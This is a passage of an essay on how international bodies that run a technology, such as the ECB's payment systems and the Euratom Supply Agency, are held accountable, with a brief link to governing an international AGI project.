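# Accountability of international bodies that operate a technology, and what it implies for an international AGI project

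## Operators, regulators and the charge of a democratic deficit

States set up international organisations by treaty. Most of the familiar ones make or enforce rules, but a few run a technology, and nuclear power shows how large the difference is. An authority that licenses reactors reads the applicant's safety case, sends inspectors and can withdraw the licence, but it does not own the reactor. The reactor would keep working even if every official at the authority resigned. A body that owns the fuel can eventually stop the reactor by withholding fuel, without forbidding anything.

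Several international bodies are on the owner's side of that line. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, builds and runs particle accelerators. Galileo is the European Union's own system of navigation satellites. Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964, owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. The Euratom Supply Agency has exclusive rights over nuclear materials in the EU. Some writers on artificial intelligence propose an international project that would build or hold artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do. Authors differ on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI.

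Critics who say that a body has a "democratic deficit" usually mean that it exercises public power that voters and their representatives cannot adequately control. Scholars developed this charge in debates about the EU, which mainly produces regulation. The arguments for and against it therefore rely on facts about the EU that may not hold for a laboratory or a satellite fleet.

### Three roles

An operator is a body that builds, owns or runs a technology, or holds the material the technology depends on. A regulator sets or enforces rules for others who hold the technology. A gatekeeper is a body whose signature or consent others need to obtain a good, even if it never handles the good itself.

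Some bodies both operate and regulate. The European Central Bank makes rules independently of governments and also runs payment systems. The United States Atomic Energy Commission produced material for weapons and licensed civilian reactors until Congress broke it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it was both promoting and policing the same industry. Combining the roles matters for accountability because an operator that writes its own safety rules has no outside regulator.

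The distinction has a precedent in *The Anatomy of Influence* (1973), Robert Cox and Harold Jacobson's comparative study of how international organisations reach decisions. The book separates "forum" organisations, which give member states a framework for exchanging views and negotiating, from "service" organisations, which carry out activities themselves. "Operator" is a narrower term than "service organisation". An agency that sends advisers to poor countries provides a service, but it is not an operator because it owns no machine and holds no stock of anything that others need.

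Some operators are intergovernmental bodies and others are supranational. In an intergovernmental body, delegates decide as their governments instruct them. A supranational body can bind states or persons without each state's consent to each decision.

### Accountability, and six questions to ask of any body

In everyday politics "accountability" means little more than good conduct, which makes it hard to test for. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, likens the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrow definition in its place. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct; the forum can put questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. (The forum here is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a council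 of states. Cox and Jacobson's forum organisations have nothing to do with it.)

Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, yet they often secure redress. An audit office may expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister, so the forum that judges need not be the one that acts. A forum that blocks or amends a decision also imposes a consequence on the body that made it. Bovens does insist that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

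The definition leaves out several things that often pass for accountability. Transparency is a precondition for it, but publishing documents does not oblige any particular forum to read them or respond. Consultation brings people in before the decision and involves no judgement afterwards. Control is a wider category that includes orders, directives, financial incentives and laws, all of which steer a body without requiring it to explain itself. Bovens's later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard for praising or blaming officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not. The mechanism is easier to look for in a treaty, because an observer can find out whether a court has jurisdiction without first deciding whether the body deserves to be sued.

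Six questions put the definition into a form that fits any body's statute and budget.

1. Who appoints its leaders? Whoever appoints them often decides on renewal or dismissal as well, and losing the post is the consequence that an official feels most directly.
2. Who can instruct it, or veto what it decides? An instruction comes before the act and belongs to control. A veto comes after the body has made up its mind, and Bovens counts it as a consequence.
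3. Who pays? Money steers conduct in advance, but a payer who may cut the next budget is also well placed to ask what happened to the last one.
4. Who can see inside? A forum that cannot obtain the records, enter the building or understand what it finds there has nothing to base its questions on.
5. Who can sue? Courts work from detailed legal standards, which makes legal accountability the least ambiguous type. The answer turns on who has standing and on whether the body enjoys immunity.
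6. Who can stop it? For a regulator, this means suspending its powers. For an operator the question has a physical side as well, since somebody must be able to switch off the machine or lock up the material.

The questions about appointment, instruction and money concern control as well as accountability, and a body can be subject to one without the other. For example, a laboratory's sponsor governments might choose its director, fund it and send it instructions by confidential letter. They would control it tightly, but no parliament could question the director and no court could hear a complaint. A citizen who objected to the laboratory's work would first have to find out which government had asked for it.

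That last difficulty is common in international bodies. Bovens describes representative democracy as a chain in which voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each is accountable to the one that delegated to it. An international body adds links to this chain and aggravates what he calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. When a council of states decides in private, for example, each minister can tell their own parliament that the others insisted on the decision.

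Good answers to the six questions do not make a body democratic. Bovens distinguishes the democratic purpose of accountability, which is popular control through elected representatives, from the constitutional purpose of preventing abuse of power and from the purpose of helping officials learn from their failures. He suggests that the EU's independent agencies do better on the constitutional test than on the democratic one. The Court of Justice, the European Ombudsman and the anti-fraud office increasingly monitor them, but the agencies' link to elected forums remains very indirect. The dispute over the democratic deficit is about how much that indirectness matters.

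### The case for and against a deficit

*Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (Follesdal and Hix, 2006) summarises the usual complaints as the "standard version", a term it takes from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler. In this account, European integration has moved power from national parliaments to ministers and officials, who can do things in Brussels that their parliaments would have stopped at home. The European Parliament is too weak to make up for this loss. Elections, including those to the European Parliament, are fought over national issues, so voters never choose between directions for Europe. The institutions are too remote and too odd for citizens to understand. As a result, policy drifts away from what majorities want, usually to the right, although the examples also include massive subsidies to farmers.

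Part of this criticism is out of date. When Follesdal and Hix wrote, most EU legislation went through a procedure that let the European Parliament do little more than delay it. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, gave the Parliament an equal say with ministers over most legislation. The complaint about elections does not depend on that procedure.

Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, took a more sweeping view. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argues that they cannot. He first defines democracy so that he can identify what falls short of it. He argues that international bodies do so because they are bureaucratic, separate from the domestic institutions through which people govern themselves, and without real participation by ordinary citizens. The growing number of democracies among member states does not change this, because the conditions for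 popular control above the level of the state are still largely missing. Dahl accepts that such bodies may pursue important goals, but he objects to calling them democratic. When he returned to the question some years later, he recalled having answered it with scepticism.

The argument is hard to refute, but it counts equally against every international body, so it can't show whether a fuel monopoly is a worse case than a committee on product standards. Andrew Moravcsik's *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002) argues that critics measure the EU against an ideal that no modern government meets, and that the fair comparison is with existing democracies. Those democracies routinely leave decisions to unelected central banks, constitutional courts and prosecutors.

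The political scientist Giandomenico Majone gives a reason for doing so in *Europe's Democratic Deficit* (1998). As Follesdal and Hix reconstruct his argument, the EU is essentially a regulatory agency. Regulation corrects market failures, and done properly it makes some people better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. An elected majority in charge of regulation would bend each decision towards its own short-term preferences, harming the minority and even its own long-term interest. Governments therefore deliberately put such decisions out of the majority's reach. The body owes the public competence and good procedure: open decision-making, review by courts and ombudsmen, protection for minority interests, and scrutiny by parliamentarians and the press. Majone thinks the EU has a credibility crisis that elections would make worse.

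Majone's argument depends on the claim that nobody loses. Once a body takes from some people and gives to others, expertise cannot settle what it should do, because experts have no special knowledge of how much a taxpayer owes a farmer. Follesdal and Hix reply that EU policies do redistribute. Farm subsidies are the clearest example, but opening a market also hurts the firms that the old barriers protected. Their reply narrows the range of cases Majone's principle covers without refuting it, and anyone who invokes the principle must show that the mandate in question has no losers.

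Moravcsik's defence does not need that claim, because he argues that the EU is too weak and too tightly bound for the deficit to be dangerous. By his 2002 figures, treaty rules capped its revenue at about 1.3 per cent of GDP, or 2 to 3 per cent of what national and local governments spent. It employed fewer people than a modest European city, about one-fortieth of the comparable US federal civilian workforce. It had no police, no army and no significant capacity to investigate. Even the most ambitious defence plans of the time would have given it control of only 2 per cent of NATO's European forces. As a first approximation, he writes, the EU "does not tax, spend, implement or coerce". National parliaments and administrations turn most of its decisions into law and carry them out.

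He adds procedural limits to these material ones. All the states must agree to any change to the founding treaty, and each must then ratify it. An ordinary directive needs between 74 and 100 per cent of the weighted votes in the Council of Ministers, a higher threshold than any national legislature sets itself. Weighted voting gives each member votes according to some measure of its size or stake, which in the Council was roughly its population. National governments constantly instruct their delegates in the Council and can recall them at will. The European Parliament can also impose consequences on the Commission. The Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in March 1999 when it faced a vote of censure, and in 2004 José Manuel Barroso withdrew his first proposed team because the Parliament was about to reject it.

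Moravcsik also explains why the EU looks less democratic than it is. It specialises in central banking, technical administration, economic diplomacy and similar functions, which national democracies also shield from elections. National governments keep control of the issues that voters in western Europe care about most, which are health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxation. The EU therefore seems remote when compared with a whole national government, but so would a national central bank. Moravcsik also argues that such insulation can serve majorities. Where a well-organised industry would otherwise capture trade policy, an insulated body may represent ordinary consumers better than an open political process does.

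The figures describe the EU of 2002. In 2020 the member states agreed that the EU should borrow up to €750 billion for a recovery fund, far more than Moravcsik's account of a fiscally weak EU would suggest. Because they agreed by unanimous consent, the borrowing weakens his fiscal argument more than his procedural one.

Follesdal and Hix accept much of this, but they disagree with both Majone and Moravcsik about contestation, by which they mean open competition for political leadership and over the direction of policy. Without it, they write, a polity is at best "an enlightened form of benevolent authoritarianism". They argue, roughly, that people do not have settled views on matters such as fisheries quotas or banking supervision, and form them when rival leaders offer alternatives and attack each other's records. Without such a contest, nobody can know whether policy matches what voters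 want, because voters have never had occasion to work out what they want. Policy might happen to suit them, but if it did not, they would have no rival team to put in office.

A reply to Moravcsik hosted by the Jacques Delors Institute (2018) gives the point some empirical support. National ministers face their voters, but the mainstream parties of left and right both support the EU, its loudest opponents are on the margins of national politics, and the public is far less convinced of the benefits of membership than elites are. In many member states, the main parties therefore do not compete over decisions that appear to come from Brussels, so voters who dislike those decisions have no mainstream party to turn to.

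Moravcsik replies that voters ignore EU questions because the questions bore them, and that inviting more participation would produce ill-informed plebiscites like the 2001 Irish referendum, in which voters rejected the Nice Treaty. This does not fully meet the objection, because the two sides agree that voters pay little attention and disagree about why. New elections will not cure apathy caused by the subject matter. But if the apathy comes from parties that keep Europe off the agenda, as Follesdal and Hix report, then Moravcsik is citing a symptom of the deficit as evidence that there is none. The evidence does not settle the matter, and the answer probably varies with the issue. Low interest is a better excuse for leaving technical standards to officials than for leaving them a decision that most people would care about if they heard of it.

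Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. A government earns legitimacy from participation ("input" legitimacy) when its decisions express what the people want, and legitimacy from results ("output" legitimacy) when its decisions solve problems that people share. This distinction shows where these arguments judge legitimacy by different standards. Dahl's argument and the contestation argument rest on participation, while Majone's rests chiefly on results. Moravcsik claims some of each.

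By Moravcsik's account, Scharpf thinks the EU's results fall short too, because its constitution makes it easy to remove barriers to trade and hard to agree on social protection, although most Europeans favour keeping their welfare states. Moravcsik calls this the most nuanced criticism of the EU that exists, but replies that the predicted race to the bottom in welfare spending has hardly happened. Scharpf also doubts that stronger elections would solve the problem. A majority vote binds the losers only if they feel that they belong to the same people as the winners, and he sees no common identity in Europe comparable to that of the older nations. Giving the European Parliament all the powers of a national one would not create it.

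### Which premises are about physical capacity

Some of these arguments, including Dahl's, apply to a body whatever it owns. A body that only published weather tables would fail his test for the same reasons as one that owned warships. The demand for contestation is similar, since we can judge whether rival leaders compete for control of a body without knowing what it owns, although a lack of rivals does more harm when the incumbents can do more.

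Majone's claim that nobody loses is harder to sustain for an operator than for a regulator, because it depends indirectly on physical capacity. A regulator can write one product standard for everybody, and one firm's compliance takes nothing away from another's. An operator usually has a limited stock or limited machine time, so somebody must wait, and those who wait are worse off. The claim is easier to sustain if the founding treaty fixes in advance who gets what and leaves the staff to apply the formula.

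Moravcsik's case depends more than the others on what the EU is physically able to do, and it has two sets of premises. Unanimity, high voting thresholds and the division of powers are matters of law, and states could also write them into an operator's charter. The small workforce, the lack of police and an army, and the reliance on national governments to carry out decisions are facts about the EU's capacity. Almost by definition, an operator does not rely on national governments in this way. A government that dislikes a directive can delay turning it into national law, but it cannot do this when the body runs the equipment itself, though the state where the equipment stands may have a different kind of leverage. A small workforce is also evidence of limited power only where the work takes many people. Setting an interest rate for a continent does not, and Moravcsik names monetary policy,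 competition policy and the conduct of trade negotiations as exceptions to the rule that the EU implements little.

He also considers the objection that his account describes the EU at one moment and that the EU may grow. He answers that it lacks the money, staff and legal authority to act in new areas, which makes it less urgent for legislators to watch it constantly. This inference is reasonable, but it also implies that a body that gains the capacity to act on its own needs closer watching than the EU of 2002 did.

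Even Bovens's definition contains an assumption of this kind. In his sense of accountability, a body explains itself after it has acted. He points out that the prospect of this may restrain the body beforehand, but the threat of sanction has to be credible. The European Parliament can make the whole Commission resign by a two-thirds vote of censure, and the threat is credible because the commissioners have no way to stay in office after losing such a vote. Where the act itself could put the body beyond the forum's control, only a veto or a physical means of stopping the act beforehand would work.

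## The European Central Bank: an independent rule-maker that also runs payment systems

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, and neither their voters nor their governments can overrule it. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, but it has no such power over the ECB. Critics of the EU's democratic deficit therefore often start with the ECB.

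Regulation is only part of the ECB's work. To carry out monetary policy, it makes rules, lends to banks and trades in financial markets. Its bond purchases during and after the debt crisis led to long litigation in Germany and before the EU's Court of Justice. It has also supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. The ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries, which together form the Eurosystem, run the computer systems through which banks pay each other.

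### What the treaties forbid and require

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB, the national central banks and the members of their decision-making bodies to seek or take instructions from anyone. Governments and EU institutions promise not to try to influence them. The ban covers every task that the treaties give the ECB, so a finance minister would break the promise by pressing the ECB's president either to lower interest rates or to restart a failed payment system in a particular order.

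Under the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), a protocol to the treaties, the Governing Council sets interest rates. It consists of the six members of the Executive Board, who manage day-to-day business, and the governors of the national central banks. Each vote on interest rates counts equally, but the 21 governors share 15 votes in rotation, and those from the five largest economies vote somewhat more often. Votes on the system's internal finances, such as the ECB's capital and the distribution of its profits, are weighted by each national central bank's share of the capital, which depends half on its country's population and half on its country's GDP.

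The European Council, made up of the heads of state and government, appoints each member of the Executive Board by qualified majority for a single eight-year term. It must consult the European Parliament but need not follow its advice. In 2012 the Parliament voted against Yves Mersch, a central banker from Luxembourg, in protest at an all-male Board, and the European Council appointed him anyway. Because members cannot serve a second term, they have no reason to please governments to win reappointment. Only the Court of Justice can remove a member, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post, and only if the Governing Council or the Executive Board asks it to. National central bank governors have similar protection. In 2019 the Court annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor, whom prosecutors suspected of corruption, because Latvia had not produced enough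 evidence.

A fixed term does not stop a member from leaving early. Christine Lagarde's term as president was to run until October 2027, but she is leaving sooner, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026). A president who chooses when to leave has some influence over which heads of government pick her successor.

The ECB's main duty in return is to report. Under Article 284(3), it sends an annual report to the Parliament, the Council of Ministers, the Commission and the European Council. The president presents the report to the Parliament, which may debate it, and parliamentary committees may hear the president and other Board members. In practice, the president appears before the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs about four times a year. There is no set penalty for a bad answer, and the Parliament cannot dismiss a Board member,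 cut the ECB's budget or reverse its decisions. The consequence that Bovens requires is therefore mostly damage to the ECB's reputation.

Legislators cannot easily change the ECB's mandate. The US Congress could change the Federal Reserve's mandate with an ordinary statute, but the ECB's objective of price stability and its independence are in the EU treaties, which all 27 member states must agree to revise. Some other provisions of the Statute, including the article on payment systems and several on the tools of monetary policy, are easier to change. Article 40 allows the Parliament and the Council to amend them by ordinary legislation, even if the ECB objects.

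### Insulation and its critics

The ECB's *Independence* page gives the official reason for all this, which is that independence is "conducive to maintaining price stability". The theory goes back to *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, and Robert Barro and David Gordon gave it a simple form in 1983. A burst of unexpected inflation makes firms hire and produce more for a while, because the wages they agreed earlier lag behind prices. Suppose, then, that a government wants to minimise

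(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much the government gains from a surprise. Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by choosing π = b/a. But workers and firms can work this out too. They expect b/a from the start, so the surprise vanishes and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs, at a loss of b²/2a. If everybody believed a promise of zero inflation, the loss would be zero. People do not believe such a promise from a government that can change its mind, so the government hands the decision to somebody who gains nothing from a surprise.

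Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. But the independence may not have caused the lower inflation. Adam Posen argued at the time that a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation can produce both.

Even if the theory is right, it justifies less independence than the ECB has. It explains why politicians should not set the interest rate, but not who should choose the inflation target. The treaties make price stability the goal without giving a number. The Governing Council itself decided in 1998 that this meant inflation below 2 per cent, and in 2021 it adopted a target of 2 per cent, with deviations in either direction equally undesirable. In Britain the government sets the target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate. This arrangement also guards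 against surprise inflation, because a government that wants a higher target has to announce it.

Interest rates also redistribute money. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the ECB raised the rate it pays on banks' deposits from −0.5 to 4 per cent. Many households in Finland and Portugal, where most mortgages have variable rates, soon paid more each month. French households with fixed-rate mortgages were largely spared, and savers gained. This weakens Majone's claim that good regulation leaves nobody worse off, and Follesdal and Hix made a similar objection. A defender of the ECB can correctly reply that high inflation redistributes money too, from savers to debtors, but someone must then weigh one group's loss against another's. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defends central bank independence, but he argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should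 not leave an independent agency to make big choices about distribution or values.

The Parliament can still question those choices, and scholars disagree about how far it should go. Mark Dawson and Adina Maricut-Akbik's *Procedural vs Substantive Accountability in EMU Governance* (2021) separates accountability for how a body reached a decision from accountability for whether the decision was a good one. Whether the ECB published the forecasts behind its rate rises is a question of procedure, while whether a rate of 4 per cent put too many people out of work is a question of substance. In a 2019 article on the ECB, written with Ana Bobić, they argue that courts and parliamentarians rely too heavily on procedure and that questioning the merits of a decision is compatible with independence. This seems right in law, since a question asked after a decision is not an instruction. But if MEPs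 make the president defend every rate rise in public, she may hesitate before the next one, and the ECB is insulated from politics to prevent that kind of pressure.

### The payment systems and the outage of 27 February 2025

A single sentence in Article 22 of the Statute allows the ECB and the national central banks to "provide facilities" for clearing and payments, and allows the ECB to make regulations in the same field. The ECB is therefore both an operator and a regulator. A separate part of the bank oversees the systems that the Eurosystem runs.

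The Eurosystem calls these systems TARGET Services. When a customer of a Spanish bank pays a supplier who banks in the Netherlands, the two banks have to settle with each other. T2 does this for large payments by moving money between the accounts that banks hold at central banks, one payment at a time and with immediate effect. T2S settles securities trades, transferring the bond or share only if the money moves at the same moment. TIPS settles instant payments in seconds. T2 and T2S have shared a single platform since March 2023, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2024*.

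On Thursday 27 February 2025 a defective hardware component disabled both T2S and T2. T2S slowed down and then became unavailable from 08:07, and T2 followed from 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority. The ECB closed the system's communication channels at 10:06 and reopened them at 18:20, according to The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday*. By those times, T2S was down for about ten hours and T2 for about eight. The deadline for completing the day's securities trades moved from 16:00 to 22:00. Instant payments in euros and Swedish kronor also had slow responses and rejections, according to an ECB notice relayed on the status page of Juni, a payments company (*Incident in TIPS affecting EUR & SEK payments*, 2025).

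Target 2 settles more than €3 trillion of payments and trades a day, according to Reuters' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system* (2025). That report said ordinary bank customers had not felt the outage. But within weeks, Reuters' *New doubts over digital-euro plan after ECB outage* (2025) described delays for thousands of households and traders, and attributed the length of the outage partly to an initial misdiagnosis by central bank technicians.

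The public had to rely on the ECB to learn what caused the outage. PostTrade 360's *T2 and T2S outage made for scare over FMI resilience* notes that the ECB's operational note the next day attributed it to a malfunctioning piece of hardware without specifying which one. ESMA gave the same cause two weeks later in a statement about the consequences for users. A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails* (2025) explains that national authorities did not expect securities depositories to impose penalties for trades that had failed to settle on 27 and 28 February. This was a sensible way to protect users, but it put no pressure on the operator.

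In an earlier failure, on 23 October 2020, the system was unable to settle fully for around 11 hours, apparently its longest unexpected outage up to then (Central Banking, *Eurozone's RTGS system suffers major outage*). The ECB commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review that year's incidents. According to an official cited in TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), the ECB had recently finished the resulting overhaul of its payment system and crisis management when the system failed again. Deloitte is an outside firm, but the ECB chose and paid it, so its review is weaker evidence of accountability than an inquiry by a body that the ECB does not pay.

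Banks that use the system can get more detail. Two weeks before the outage, Writzl (2025), in *Operational matters*, told the T2 coordination group why the system had started a new business day late on 9 January. Data that staff had entered to prepare for the Danish krone joining in April had blocked the changeover. Such a group understands the answers and can ask follow-up questions, but it cannot dismiss anybody, and its members cannot get central bank money from another supplier.

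### The digital euro

Representatives of four of the European Parliament's eight groups said the outage raised questions about the ECB's ability. They had some leverage because the ECB wanted Parliament to pass a law on a digital euro, which would be central bank money that the public could hold and spend electronically. At present the public can hold central bank money only as cash, since the balance in an ordinary bank account is a claim on a commercial bank.

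The Commission proposed the law in June 2023, and governments agreed their position in December 2025 (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers hold key to digital euro as ECB readies mid-2029 launch*). The full Parliament backed a negotiating mandate by 416 votes to 169 in July 2026 (Daily Sabah, *Digital Euro*). Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 18 and 19 November without reaching agreement. They still disagreed about whether shops must accept the currency, what banks may charge for distributing it and how much of it one person may hold (ABC Color, *El BCE comenzará la prueba piloto del euro digital*, 2026).

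In the meantime, the ECB has been developing the platform that would issue and distribute the digital euro, has selected network suppliers and has revised its draft rulebook after assessing more than 4,000 comments. These details come from the ECB's *Digital euro progress report* (2026), published on 2 December, as summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed*. In the second half of 2027, staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks are to start paying merchants with a "beta digital euro", with the help of 36 payment companies.

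The pilot will use something close to the planned currency before the legal basis for issuing it exists, as The Paypers' *ECB digital euro progress report sets path to 2027 pilot* points out. The ECB relies on existing payment law for the pilot. In its FAQ, it classes the online beta version as "scriptural money", the same legal category as money in bank accounts. The beta version will be a liability of the Eurosystem's central banks, but not a banknote or coin.

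The ECB has gone further on its own authority in settlement between financial firms. Its Governing Council approved a system called Pontes in July 2025, and the system went live on 21 September 2026, according to the ECB's *Pontes* page. Pontes connects TARGET to platforms that record securities on distributed ledgers (databases that several parties maintain jointly). The ECB had initially presented the launch as a pilot but dropped that label before the system went live, as Ledger Insights reported in *Europe's wCBDC Project Pontes drops pilot label*.

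The retail currency needs legislation because only the legislators can make it legal tender and require shops to accept it. The draft law would also limit the ECB's control over the design. Under the version the Parliament's economics committee approved in June, the Commission would act on the ECB's recommendation to set a cap on how much a person may hold, according to Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation*. The cap matters to banks, which would lose deposits if savers moved large sums into digital euros.

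So the Parliament and the Council hold a veto over the digital euro that they lack over interest rates. The ECB has promised to decide on issuance only after they adopt the law. But their veto weakens as the ECB spends money and signs contracts. Development will cost about €1.3 billion, according to the Particle.news digest *ECB Moves Digital Euro to Final Prep Phase*. The ECB said in its *Interview with Jornal de Negocios* that a legislative delay would make it revisit "the timetable, not the project". *Digital Euro* (2026) criticizes the ECB for fixing key design decisions before consulting the public and never discussing alternatives. The ECB held around 20 meetings a month with merchants, consumers and others in 2026, but these address this criticism only if the design could still change when they took place.

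The European Parliament has questioned the ECB frequently about the digital euro. In November 2025 Piero Cipollone, the Executive Board member responsible for the project, told the Parliament's economics committee that this was his seventh exchange with it on the subject (Cipollone 2025, *The digital euro*). Some questions have concerned the project's merits. Fernando Navarrete, the MEP steering the law through the Parliament, asked whether the ECB would take account of private companies solving Europe's dependence on American card firms before it decided to issue a digital euro (Ledger Insights, *ECB's Cipollone pushes back on offline-only digital euro proposal*).

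Attendance has been less consistent. At the start of a hearing in July 2025, Navarrete and only one of the MEPs following the law for other groups were in the room, according to ESTA's *Report on the hearing in ECON with P Cipollone and V Dombrovskis* (2025). ESTA represents companies that transport and handle cash, so it has an interest in the project failing, but anyone can check the claim against the video of the hearing.

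### Which role is easier to hold to account

The same people set interest rates and answer for the payment systems, and the same ban on instructions protects them in both roles. The justification for the ban is weaker for payments. In monetary policy, the theory is that a government might create surprise inflation to help it win an election, but no government would gain votes from a surprise hardware failure. A better reason to keep ministers away from the payment systems is that one of them might try to block a rival's payments. With Galileo, the EU did the opposite and let ministers issue instructions when security is at stake.

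An operator's failures are easier to detect than a rule-maker's. Economists may argue for years about whether an interest rate of 4 per cent was too high, but on 27 February 2025 every bank in the euro area could see that payments had stopped. The reasons for an operator's failure are harder for outsiders to check. The Governing Council explains its interest-rate decisions at a press conference, and any economist can test the reasoning against public data, but only people with access to the hardware can test an explanation of a crash. TimesLIVE reports that even the locations of TARGET's four servers are secret. There are good security reasons for that.

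Auditors have access that parliamentarians lack. Under the Statute, external auditors approved by the Council of Ministers may examine all the ECB's books. The EU's Court of Auditors may examine only the operational efficiency of the ECB's management. This excludes the merits of monetary policy but could include how the ECB runs a payment system. The Governing Council's meetings are confidential.

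Nobody can use the budget to discipline the ECB in either role. The national central banks are its only shareholders, and it funds itself from its own income. It lost €7.9 billion in 2024 and carried the loss forward without asking any parliament for money. Users pay fees for TARGET, but a dissatisfied bank can hardly withhold them, because it needs the system to pay other banks.

The ECB is probably easier to challenge in court as an operator of payment systems than as a rule-maker. The Court of Justice can review the ECB's acts, but a private person must usually show that an act concerns them directly and individually, which few borrowers could show for an interest rate. A bank affected by an outage can point to a specific payment that failed and when it failed. The Eurosystem writes the terms on which banks join TARGET, and the compensation scheme in those terms is modest, covering lost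 interest and administrative costs. A household whose wages arrived late has no contract with the ECB and would normally complain to its own bank.

The Parliament and the Council could narrow the ECB's powers over payment systems by ordinary legislation, while taking away its control of interest rates would require a new treaty. A government could also physically seize a server site on its territory. But the outage gave a sense of what would happen if TARGET stayed off, and switching it off is a poor threat because the damage would fall far more on banks, firms and households than on ECB officials. Legislators can still refuse the digital euro with little disruption. Once millions of people keep money in it, they would need another way to pay before it could be stopped.

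## The Euratom Supply Agency: exclusive rights over nuclear materials

An electricity company in the EU that wants to buy uranium for its reactors needs the signature of the Euratom Supply Agency, an office in Luxembourg with 17 staff. The agency belongs to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six governments founded in 1957 alongside the European Economic Community. Euratom is still legally separate from the EU, although all EU states are members and it shares the EU's Commission, Council, Parliament and Court.

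Euratom's founders expected uranium to be scarce. To prevent states with mines, or with good connections in Washington, from leaving the others short, they gave one agency the right to buy the material and share it out. The Euratom Supply Agency began work on 1 June 1960, according to its legal page. Uranium has been plentiful for most of the time since, but the treaty still gives the Agency these powers.

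### The powers in Chapter 6

Chapter 6 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) covers three classes of material: mined ores, source materials (mainly natural uranium and thorium) and special fissile materials (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium). Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 above its natural level of 0.7 per cent.

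A producer inside the Community must offer its output to the Agency before using, transferring or storing it. Articles 52 and 57 give the Agency a right of option, which lets it take the material ahead of any other buyer by contracting with the producer. If the Agency declines, the producer may process the material and offer the Agency the result, or ask the Commission for permission to sell abroad on terms no better than those it offered the Agency. Special fissile materials may leave the Community only through the Agency.

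Articles 52 and 64 also give the Agency an exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, wherever the material comes from. Today this right matters much more than the option, because the EU imports all the fresh uranium it needs. A German utility, for example, cannot complete a purchase from a Canadian mine without the Agency.

Article 60 describes how the Agency was supposed to match buyers with sellers. Users tell it the quantity, kind and origin of the materials they need, with delivery dates and prices, and producers tell it what they can offer. The Agency announces the offers to all users, collects orders by a deadline and states the terms on which it can fill them. If it cannot fill every order in full, it divides the supply in proportion to the orders.

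In return, Article 61 obliges the Agency to meet every order unless "legal or material obstacles" prevent it. A material obstacle would be a lack of uranium. The chapter does not define a legal obstacle, and the German utility KLE later disputed the term's scope with the Agency. Under Article 65, the Agency may choose which country imported material comes from, but only if the user gets conditions at least as good as those in its order.

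Under Article 66, users may ask the Commission to let them contract directly with foreign suppliers if the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices. The permission lasts a year, and the Commission can extend it. Users must show each proposed contract to the Commission, which has a month to object that it conflicts with the treaty's objectives. This protects users reasonably well when the Agency fails to find uranium, but much less when it deliberately refuses to supply them, since they would have to ask the Commission, which supervises the Agency, to exempt them from the policy behind the refusal.

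### Owning fuel without holding it

Under Article 86, special fissile materials, which include enriched uranium, belong to the Community, whoever produced or imported them. Natural uranium does not, so a utility loses legal title to its uranium when a plant in the EU enriches it. The utility loses little else, because Article 87 gives the holder an unlimited right to use and consume the material, subject to the Agency's option and to the rules on health and safeguards (inspections and record-keeping to check that nobody diverts civil material to weapons). In practice, utilities treat their enriched fuel as their own asset.

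The arrangement was less unusual in 1957 than it looks now, because the US government also owned all such material in the United States until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Community ownership covers only material under Euratom safeguards. Article 84 exempts material intended for defence from those safeguards, so France owns its weapons plutonium.

The Community has title to the fuel but does not physically control it. The material sits in power stations and factories, protected by the operators' fences and national police. The Agency has no warehouse or guards, and it does not carry out inspections. A department of the Commission runs the safeguards, which covered almost all of the EU's 539,000 tonnes of civil nuclear material in 2024.

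If a company breaks the safeguards rules, Article 83 allows the Commission to withdraw the company's nuclear material or to place the company under outside administrators for up to four months. The Commission used the second power in 1990 against a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, that had improperly exported nuclear material. The treaty requires the Commission and the state concerned to agree on the administrators, so the German government had to accept them too. An owner that wants its property back therefore needs the help of the state where the property is. Any plan for several countries to share custody of an AI model's weights would have to deal with the same problem.

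### How the Agency works in practice

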